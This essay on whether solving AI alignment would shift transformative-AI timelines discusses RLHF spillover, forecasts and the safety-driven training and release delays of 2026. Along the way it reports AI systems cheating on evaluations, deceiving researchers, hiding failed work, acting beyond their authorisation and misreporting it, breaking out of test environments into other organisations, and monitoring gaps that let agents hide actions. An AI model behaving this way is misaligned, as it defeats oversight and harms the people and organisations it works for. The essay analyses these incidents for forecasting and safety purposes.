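# Would solving AI alignment change when transformative AI arrives, and how should forecasts account for it?

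## What an AI timeline measures and what it would mean to solve alignment

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. Researchers also use "alignment" for the work of making systems aligned. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a specified AI milestone. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Many published timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but forecasters define that threshold differently.

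People who argue about whether solving alignment would bring TAI sooner, delay it or leave the date unchanged often mean different dates by "timeline" and different achievements by "solving alignment". Part of the disagreement disappears once they specify both.

### Four dates

A powerful AI system has at least four important dates: when its developer finishes training it, when the developer's staff start using it for their own work, when customers get access, and, if the system is powerful enough, when it visibly changes the economy, which happens much later. A milestone's readiness date falls at the start of this sequence. It is the date on which a system capable of the milestone exists, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it.

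In autumn 2026, staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, were using three models that it had not yet released. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied the company for eleven weeks, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises its findings. Anthropic finished training the models in July, August–September and September–October, and had released none of them when METR published on 5 November. Users of the strongest one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though this figure comes from informal polls and interviews and deserves some caution.

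The choice of date also changes the measured trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that the pace of progress has hardly changed, apart from one jump. Including the internal models raises the estimated pace to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

Forecasting questions often resolve on a public event because a judge can check it. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, a 2022 essay on the forecasting platform of that name, notes that the platform's main AGI question resolves on something that happens after the system is created. The essay treats the gap as unimportant on a scale of years, which was reasonable when the median forecast was 2037. The gap matters more to a forecaster who expects the milestone next year. The essay also gives a small example of such a gap.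 DeepMind's go program AlphaGo beat a professional player in October 2015, but DeepMind kept the match quiet until 27 January 2016, and only afterwards did a related Metaculus forecast climb from 29% to 90%.

The lag before the economy changes is longer. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) estimates that the effects of AI that companies had already deployed by April 2026 would take more than a decade to play out, even if all progress stopped then. That is a commentator's estimate, not a measurement, but *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes a similar lag. In its scenario where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, there is little AI adoption outside the software industry by then. If the same milestone comes in 2035, AI at the level of early 2026 has had about a decade to spread. In the 2045 scenario,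 it has probably been part of ordinary economic life for a while.

Suppose a developer will finish training a system in March 2028. Its reviewers worry that the system conceals failed work, and they expect to need until March 2029 to approve it for customers. A researcher then finds a training method that removes the concealment, and the reviewers approve the system in September 2028. Customers get it six months earlier, and its effects on offices and hospitals start about six months earlier too. The training date stays at March 2028, because chips and research ideas determined it. A forecaster of economic growth should therefore account for the new method, but a forecaster of when such a system will first exist can ignore it in this example.

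### Four meanings of "solved"

In the weakest sense, researchers have solved alignment when they have a method that works on current models. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, came close to saying in November 2025 that they had one. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged most large language models to be fairly well aligned, with some known problems, but said he remained very worried about future ones.

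Even his verdict on current models is harder to defend a year later. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and co-invented a standard method of training models on human feedback, gave three lectures in November 2026. According to the summary that opens *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Christiano's main evidence is an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation.

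In a stronger sense, solving alignment requires a method that works on systems more capable than their overseers, whether people or other AI models. This is harder because training and monitoring depend on recognising bad behaviour, which overseers may miss in work beyond their own ability. Forethought argues that the most workable protections use weaker, trusted models to train, watch and constrain stronger ones, and that these protections become less effective when capabilities rise quickly. So a method might succeed if progress is gradual and fail if it is abrupt. The speed of AI development therefore affects whether alignment works, and solving alignment may also affect that speed.

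An alignment method could work on very capable systems without anyone being able to prove that it does. The basic difficulty, as Singh (2026) states in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, is that tests can reveal failures but cannot establish that no serious failure remains. More testing helps with the failures that testers think to look for, but it helps less if a system behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

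In the last sense, which is social, alignment is "solved" when the people who decide on release accept that the system is aligned well enough. The assurance date is the date they accept this. These people may be executives, a company board or a regulator, and they can accept weak evidence or reject strong evidence. Metaculus used something like this sense when it asked whether the control problem would be "considered solved" before AGI.

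Release decisions depend on what these people believe, so a false solution that they believe in can move a release date as far as a true one. In the example above, the September 2028 date is the same whether the method removed the concealment or taught the system to conceal better. The second outcome is a realistic worry because, according to Christiano and Wiblin, models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, which lowers the measured rate of cheating and makes the fix look successful. The difference between a true and a false solution would show up after release, when a failure could lead the developer to withdraw the system or a government to restrict it. A true solution that nobody accepts would not change the release date.

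Outsiders are not always well placed to correct a developer's judgement. A related example concerns risk from automated research rather than alignment itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that the company had by then crossed its own early warning threshold. The public lacks the unusual access that METR had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. The assessment adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

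Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has raised the more basic objection that whether alignment gets "solved" may be the wrong question. He compares it to the first moon launch, where people would ask whether the rocket will reach the moon, not whether engineers will solve the rocket alignment problem beforehand. He adds that aligning the first AGI may not even be the right goal, and suggests asking what share of the resources under AI control ends up serving human purposes. That share could be anywhere from none to all, so alignment need not become solved on any particular day.

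This is a good objection to any forecast that treats "alignment solved" as a single event. It is weaker against questions about release, because releasing a model, like a launch, involves a yes-or-no decision. A forecaster can avoid most of the problem by naming the system, the task and the decision, for example by asking whether a particular company's reviewers will approve a particular kind of system for unsupervised work by a given date.

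### When an alignment result can move a date

A result in alignment moves a date only if it relaxes the binding constraint, meaning the factor that currently sets the date. Relaxing any other factor changes nothing. Suppose a developer follows a release condition, a rule of holding back a capable system until there is accepted evidence of its alignment. Then:

release date = the later of the readiness date and the assurance date

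With readiness in March 2028 and assurance in March 2029, bringing assurance forward by six months brings release forward by six months. Bringing it forward by eighteen months brings release forward by only twelve, because there is nothing to release before March 2028. If assurance was already going to come before readiness, better alignment doesn't make release any earlier in this way.

The same logic limits gains in research. Readers of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, discussed a team that spends half its time on coding and half on other work, where each unit of output needs both in fixed proportion. If coding took no time, the team could put all its time into the other work and double its output, but no further improvement in coding would raise output more. Real constraints are usually softer, since a team can often substitute one input for another, so improving a factor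 other than the bottleneck has a small effect instead of none. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion of his analysis.

There are six main routes by which alignment work could move a date:

- Some alignment research also makes systems more capable or more profitable (capability spillover), which should bring all four dates forward.
- Building an aligned system can cost extra money, time or performance (the alignment tax), which pushes dates later unless researchers find a cheaper method.
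- Where a release condition is holding back a finished system, accepted evidence of alignment brings release and economic change forward and leaves that system's training date alone.
- Developers who trust their AI systems can hand over more of their research to them, which brings the training of later systems forward if lack of trust was what limited the handover.
- Better safety changes how competitors behave, and the direction is unclear, because it can remove a reason for caution or make it cheaper to be careful.
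- If developers or governments have agreed to slow down until alignment improves, a solution ends the delay and brings dates forward, while evidence that the problem is harder than expected extends it.

An agreed slowdown is a real possibility. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up.

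### Forecasts and alignment at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has published one of the shortest detailed timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The forecast for the AI researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it leaves out one of the routes listed above.

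Their largest single reason was METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate covers only one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which had a probability under 4% even in their most aggressive model, then less than three months old. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates further and finds that the acceleration, if it compounds, implies superintelligence within a year, though she calls this extrapolation naive. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 at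 somewhat under 50%.

The group's forecasts have also changed a lot within the year. Observer reports that in February 2026 its members judged that progress was about two-thirds as fast as in their scenario and moved their AGI forecast later, to between 2029 and 2032. By April they were moving their forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is a lower bar than AGI, reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

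An expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute is at the slow end, with a median AGI date of 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. According to Lee (2026), in the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms top-10% professionals in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which in October predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody can say how to score the prediction.

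Different definitions do not explain the gap between 2027 and 2050. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks requires more skill than the panel's AGI, yet the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. Timing explains some of the difference, since the panel answered in April and May, months before METR's study. Track records are some evidence against the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. However, 18 months is a short test for a forecast about 2050. Both forecasts also concern what AI systems can do, and neither gives a date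 for the transformed economy.

There is less disagreement about alignment. Christiano, speaking for himself, calls the existing fixes "promising but partial", and Christiano and Wiblin add that none can yet be counted on to work. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him saying that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to depart from its "default path". Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman researcher in 2027 and say more bluntly that companies are not on track to align it. If they are right about both, that system's readiness date will come before anyone has good grounds to declare it aligned.

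## Alignment research that makes AI more capable and attracts money

Customers want an AI system that does what they ask, doesn't insult them and doesn't make things up. Alignment researchers want much the same, so their work can bring TAI closer even if nobody intends it. This capability spillover can happen when a new technique gets better work out of an existing model. It can also happen when a technique makes a model easier to sell without changing its abilities, because the sales bring in money for larger training runs.

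The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safety researchers developed it from 2017, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022. People still disagree about whether this brought powerful AI forward by days, months or more.

### How RLHF works

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. If a user asks it a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers use RLHF to turn it into a model that answers:

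1. Contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each of many new prompts, and human raters rank them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts the rankings. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%.
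3. Developers train the first model by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its step 1 version, because otherwise it tends to find answers that score well and read badly.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early result, InstructGPT, in 2022. Raters preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model was better at doing what people asked, although it contained no more knowledge than GPT-3. Companies have an obvious reason to adopt a method that can make a model more useful than one over a hundred times its size.

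The people who developed RLHF wanted it to be a foundation for harder alignment work. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recounts that he joined OpenAI in 2017 to work on RLHF. In 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to apply it to language models, which required a lot of new infrastructure. Christiano later took over that team and refined the method until it looked ready for use in products.

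RLHF is now only one part of "post-training", the developers' term for all training after the initial text prediction. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in late 2022, replaces many of the human judgements with those of a model that applies written principles. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) relied heavily on reinforcement learning with mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. This newer training is used mainly to raise capability and needs no human raters. RLHF gave companies early practice in applying reinforcement learning to language models, but the newer training also draws on older work with games, so RLHF is only partly responsible for it.

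### Did RLHF bring powerful AI forward?

Christiano argues that the speed-up was small. Imitating good answers (step 1 alone) works nearly as well, and developers had cruder fixes for the most obvious problems. It also became increasingly certain that someone would try RLHF as models improved. He guesses that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including work on early language models, sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

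Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited most of that effect to RLHF. He also doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon, because he said the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. DeepMind had described such a system, the chatbot Sparrow, two months before ChatGPT's release. But Irving had moved to DeepMind by then and was a senior member of the Sparrow team, so Sparrow is weak evidence that outsiders would have developed RLHF independently.

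Christiano replied that comparisons between an OpenAI model trained by imitation and its RLHF-trained successor showed real but modest differences. He thought ChatGPT caused a sensation because OpenAI had trained it for conversation and opened it to everyone when few people realised how good language models had become. He expected that people would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. The InstructGPT results partly support him, because raters placed models trained only on example answers above plain GPT-3, though below the RLHF models. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so if he is right, ChatGPT brought the rush of investment forward by about that much.

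Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post from an AI safety company in London, disputes the idea that someone else would soon have done the same work. It argues that before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little market pressure, so good ideas could go unused. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before answering. According to the post, a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it spread. The post offers no measurements, and neither does a commenter who replied that the trick spread when models became good enough to benefit from it and that labs had already discussed it many times.

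Conjecture also argues that small early gains compound into large later ones. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, pointed out in the comments that simple exponential growth does not work this way. If capability C grows in proportion to itself, so that dC/dt = kC, a discovery that multiplies C by m brings every later milestone forward by ln(m)/k, regardless of when it occurs. If capability doubles every year, a 5% gain brings later milestones forward by about 26 days, whether it comes one year or ten years before TAI.

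Compounding matters more if progress is faster than exponential, for instance because better AI speeds up AI research. If capability C grows as dC/dt = kC², it goes to infinity at a finite date, and a 5% gain in capability removes about 4.8% of the time remaining. That is nearly six months if ten years remain and 17 days if one year remains. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic makes this case more relevant than it was in 2023.

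Early gains count for less towards the overall timeline because chips, data centres and trained staff take time to build up, however impressive AI looks. In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a writer who is very probably Christiano suggests that making AI look one year more advanced today might bring the overall timeline forward by half a year. Applying that ratio to the three and a half months above gives a little under two months for ChatGPT as a whole, and less for RLHF. However, preliminary data on AI and other technologies suggested to a researcher at AI Impacts that a large advance does not slow later progress, though they had done no rigorous statistics.

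The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen puts more weight on public acceptance. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He argues that newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned racial slurs from Twitter users in 2016. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he expects improved alignment techniques to continue to make each more capable generation acceptable to customers, governments and the media.

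In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes how the effect works but does not estimate its size, and some of his evidence supports Christiano's view. He says that Tay's failure helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop RLHF and Constitutional AI. If so, companies had a strong reason to fix offensive chatbots whether or not anyone worried about superintelligence. That market pressure makes alignment work profitable, but it also makes it likely that someone else would have done the work.

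RLHF seems most likely to have caused a speed-up of weeks, or at most a few months. The speed-up could be much larger only if, without RLHF, the rush of investment would have come well after GPT-4. That is possible, but Habryka's case for it rests mostly on how slowly other labs had moved before ChatGPT.

### An estimate for alignment research as a whole

RLHF may be unusual, since most alignment research never ends up in a famous product. Another comment under Conjecture's post, again probably Christiano's, estimates the effect of the whole field by multiplying three numbers:

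- **A** is the number of researchers working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers. The comment puts it at 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
- **B** is how much these researchers speed up capabilities by accident, compared with what they would achieve if they worked on capabilities directly. The guess is 10%.
- **C** is how much harm a month of faster capabilities does, compared with the good that a month of faster safety research does. The guess is 10, because much else that reduces risk also needs time.

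A × B × C comes to between 1% and 10%, which means the harm from spillover cancels that share of the safety work's value. The commenter then lowers the estimate to about 1%, partly because capabilities research causes less than 30% of the progress towards powerful AI. The rest comes from sources such as more computing power and experience with products.

A × B gives the speed-up, which is 0.1% to 1%. Over ten years, that brings TAI forward by between four days and five weeks. Forecasting the date doesn't require C, because C is a judgement about value.

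The commenter expects most disagreement to be about B. Many people in AI safety seem to put it nearer 100%, and some put it at 1,000% for good alignment work. At 100%, the speed-up over ten years rises to between five weeks and about a year. At 1,000%, with A at 10%, safety researchers would be adding as much to capabilities as the entire field does, which is hard to believe. But all three numbers are guesses, and an average for the field is little help in predicting the effect of another technique like RLHF.

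### Research that cannot be hurried

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rejects the common argument that a project is worthwhile if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. He thinks this argument overlooks research that takes many years no matter how many people work on it.

In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of these, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, which different people can work on at the same time but nobody can speed up. Suppose AGI is 26 years away. Alignment would be ready with a year to spare. Now suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of the shared work but, as a side effect, brings AGI forward by two years. Only 24 years remain, so the 25-year pieces will be finished a year late.

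In this model, spillover makes the readiness date earlier but doesn't change the assurance date. A developer who waited for good evidence of alignment would release the system after 25 years instead of 26, only one year earlier even though AGI came two years earlier. The danger Soares describes comes from developers who release without waiting for that evidence.

Soares's conclusion depends on how much alignment work is of the slow kind. He points to fields where progress needed new concepts, such as general relativity and algebraic geometry, and notes that new ideas sometimes wait for a new generation of researchers. The source of the A × B × C estimate objects that Soares offers no real evidence that alignment is slow in this way while capabilities research is not. If capabilities research has slow parts too, spillover into its faster parts would not bring AGI forward. Soares's case is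 strongest if alignment needs a new theory of how minds work. It is weaker if researchers can align each generation of systems with improved versions of current methods, which is mostly engineering that many people can share.

Worry about spillover also hinders alignment research. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* accepts that governments or groups of companies might usefully slow AI down, but argues against individuals holding back their own work. MIRI, for example, decided in 2018 to keep most of its research private by default, and someone involved later called the organisation overly cautious. Researchers who keep results to themselves learn less from each other, and the companies building the most powerful systems never see their methods. Anyone who works out how to build an aligned general intelligence will also learn something about building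 general intelligence, so avoiding all spillover means avoiding much of the most promising work.

One reader answered that waiting sometimes does little harm. If an idea is correct and AGI developers are bound to discover it, a researcher can keep quiet until they do and then build on it openly. That works for single ideas, but it is harder to defend as a rule for whole areas of research. According to an estimate in the A × B × C comment, if safety researchers avoided 30% of possible topics, they would lose at least two to four times as much as from a 30% cut across the board. That is a large loss if spillover brings AGI only weeks closer.

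### Do safety and capability rise together?

Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how far common measures of safety actually measure capability. For many language models, they combined each model's results on standard capability tests into one score, then compared it with the model's results on safety tests. More capable models scored higher on many of the safety tests, including those of truthfulness and human preference, but did worse on tests of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, because they had more of that knowledge.

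Given these correlations, a developer can report progress on some safety tests just by training a bigger model. Larger models may do better on both kinds of test, so the correlations do not show that safety work makes models more capable.

Experiments that add safety training to an existing model are more informative about cause. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and found that the models became safer but worse at reasoning. In *STAR-1*, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and safety scores improved by 40% on average while reasoning fell by only 1.1%. The loss in reasoning therefore depends heavily on the method, and careful training can make it small. Neither experiment found that safety training improved reasoning.

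Alignment also includes preventing the kind of cheating that Christiano and Wiblin described in November 2026, not just refusing harmful requests. A programming agent that rigs its tests leaves the customer with broken software, so a real fix would make the agent both better aligned and more useful. Ability tests also don't measure alignment's commercial effect. A model that loses a point on a reasoning test but never embarrasses its owner may earn more, and the money can pay for a larger successor.

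### Researchers and computing power taken from capabilities

Alignment work can also delay TAI, because it uses people and chips that could have gone into capabilities. Christiano guesses that 10% more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work and progress depends heavily on computing power. He guesses that safety researchers making up 10% of the field would speed up capabilities by less than 1%, even if they ignored spillover. On these guesses, moving 10% of the field from capabilities to safety would slow progress by about 2%, or a little over two months in ten years.

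That applies only to people who would otherwise have worked on capabilities, and many would not have. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* says that more qualified people want to do alignment research than there are jobs for. If so, a new alignment job may go to someone who would never have worked on capabilities, and so take nobody away from that work.

Computing power involves a more direct trade-off, because a chip running a safety experiment cannot train a new model at the same time. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never provided the promised share. Even the full amount would soon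 have been much less than 20% of OpenAI's growing supply. Forecasters should check how much computing power companies actually use for alignment before assuming that it delays AI development.

### Which alignment work spills over most

Alignment research contributes most to capabilities and investment when it fixes a fault that also puts off customers. Examples include training on human feedback and work that makes systems reliable in unfamiliar situations or stops them from confidently stating falsehoods.

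Scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge, may now have the largest effect. Christiano says that training systems to give more correct answers on such tasks is among the work he is most excited about. Developers already use automatic checks to improve models in mathematics and programming, but they have no equivalent for judging a business strategy or a new scientific theory. A reliable way to judge these would help overseers notice bad advice and let developers train models to give better advice.

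Within a single alignment topic, some goals improve capabilities more than others. Making a model's beliefs more accurate makes it more capable. Getting it to report honestly what it already believes adds less capability, though customers would still value it.

It is less clear whether interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, makes AI more capable. Soares supports this research but thinks researchers should stop publishing openly if what they learn could significantly advance capabilities. So far, it is hard to find a leading model that improved because of interpretability.

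Tests for deception or dangerous abilities, and experiments that deliberately reproduce failures to study them, probably spill over least because neither gives customers a better product. Theoretical work is less predictable. Soares thinks unusual research is less likely to shorten timelines, but could shorten them a lot if it does. Mainstream work is more likely to shorten them, but only slightly, because someone else would often have had the same idea within months or a few years.

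## How unsolved alignment delays the release and use of AI systems

Better evidence of alignment leads to earlier release only if developers are holding back finished systems because they lack such evidence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in 2023 that alignment could well be the binding constraint on deploying AGI.

Aschenbrenner's argument is mostly about public reaction. He asked whether society would let a company deploy a system that had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and imagined a drug company applying for approval with similar odds. He expected the reaction to come suddenly, as it did in early 2020, when the US went from largely ignoring covid to locking down within weeks. Journalists, employees, politicians and the national security establishment would all press the developer for proof of safety. He expected much of this response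 to be incompetent, but it can still block a release, and frightened people may demand more caution than the risk justifies.

He also thought the proof would have to be unambiguous. Since people cannot reliably check a superhuman system's work, the evidence about it may stay unclear until very late. He doubted that anyone would accept "probably not" as a developer's answer to whether its AGI will go out of control.

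Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had considered the same decision from the developer's side in 2022, comparing AI companies to people racing each other through a minefield where a single mine could kill them all. Moving too fast may cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly may let a less careful rival deploy a dangerous system first, so even a careful developer has a reason to release before the evidence is complete.

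Karnofsky also pointed out that making a system safe enough to sell could take much less work than making it safe, because training can conceal misbehaviour instead of removing it, and the product would still seem reliable to customers. If developers release such systems before alignment is solved, solving it later won't change the release date.

Aschenbrenner's account predicts long delays between finishing a system and releasing it, which solving alignment could eliminate. Karnofsky's account predicts shorter delays, because competition and superficial fixes can end them even if alignment remains unsolved. Until 2026, there was little evidence to decide between the two accounts.

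### The delays of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations during tests. Most of the year's delays came after the July incident:

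| When (2026) | Developer | What it held back | Stated cause | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | The model's skill at finding software flaws | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in | Start of the hold not public |
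| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Alignment and security after its own models' break-ins | Several weeks |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained internet access | 11 days |
| From 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | The model exceeded its authorisation and reported poorly on its work | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
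| Autumn | Anthropic | General release of some newer models | Filters against misuse not yet good enough | Still in force on 30 November |
| From November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | Protection against theft, and alignment | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

OpenAI announced its August pause on the 18th, while the largest run was still on hold, and Anthropic described its own pause in a post on the 31st.

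Five of the eight delays held up training, and three held up a release. Stopping training delays both a system's readiness and its release, and may also delay the readiness of later systems. Safety delays therefore matter even to a forecaster who only wants to know when a system will first exist.

In September, OpenAI paused training of its frontier models for 11 days after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, fixed the flaws they found and restricted internet access. Training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in ANI's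 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, and outsiders could only partly check that decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a pilot review on 22 October. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the patches.

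### Which delays would a solution have prevented?

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of misalignment stopping a release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model fell short at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what kind of work it had done.

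Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a model at about that level. They could still use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so they went without only the improvement over that model.

OpenAI cannot have solved alignment in general in the seven weeks between shelving one model and releasing the next, so it must have had a lower standard for release, which it could meet with ordinary improvements. A general solution would have saved those seven weeks at most.

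Concern about misuse caused the year's longest delay, and solving alignment would have helped less with that delay. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reports that Anthropic cancelled the release of Mythos in April because the model was good at finding software flaws, then released a version under tighter restrictions in June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the delay from February. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, he wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead because of the delay.

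A model that does exactly what its user wants is dangerous if the user wants to attack a hospital's computers. A model that also reliably follows its developer's rules could refuse, but finding a software flaw takes the same work whether the user means to repair it or exploit it, so the developer still has to work out who is asking. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough for Anthropic to release the newer models it is holding until its misuse filters improve.

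Containment, meaning the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment, is harder to separate from alignment. A configuration error made OpenAI's September incident possible, but a well-aligned model would not have exploited it, so solving alignment might have prevented the incident and the pause. Developers would still need barriers during training, because a method that produces an aligned model at the end does not guarantee that the model behaves well halfway through. OpenAI ended the pause by improving the barriers, so a developer that can contain a model may not need to align it before continuing to train it.

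Alignment is only one of the reported reasons for Anthropic's latest delay. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, and Tech Trenches notes that the prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason.

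Better alignment does not stop theft, and a thief can retrain a stolen model to behave differently. If the security work takes six weeks and the alignment work goes on alongside it, solving alignment on the first day would not have let training start any earlier. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic was raising its standards before training a more capable model, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects to meet them.

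If we generously assume that solving alignment would have prevented every delay in the table except the two that came from misuse, OpenAI would have gained about one month and Anthropic two or three. OpenAI would have avoided pauses of 14 and 11 days and perhaps gained a little more time on its largest run. Anthropic would have gained at least six weeks on its next model and several weeks of work in its riskier training environments.

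The real gain would be smaller, since neither company stopped work altogether. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic's small-scale research has continued during the latest delay. However, Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

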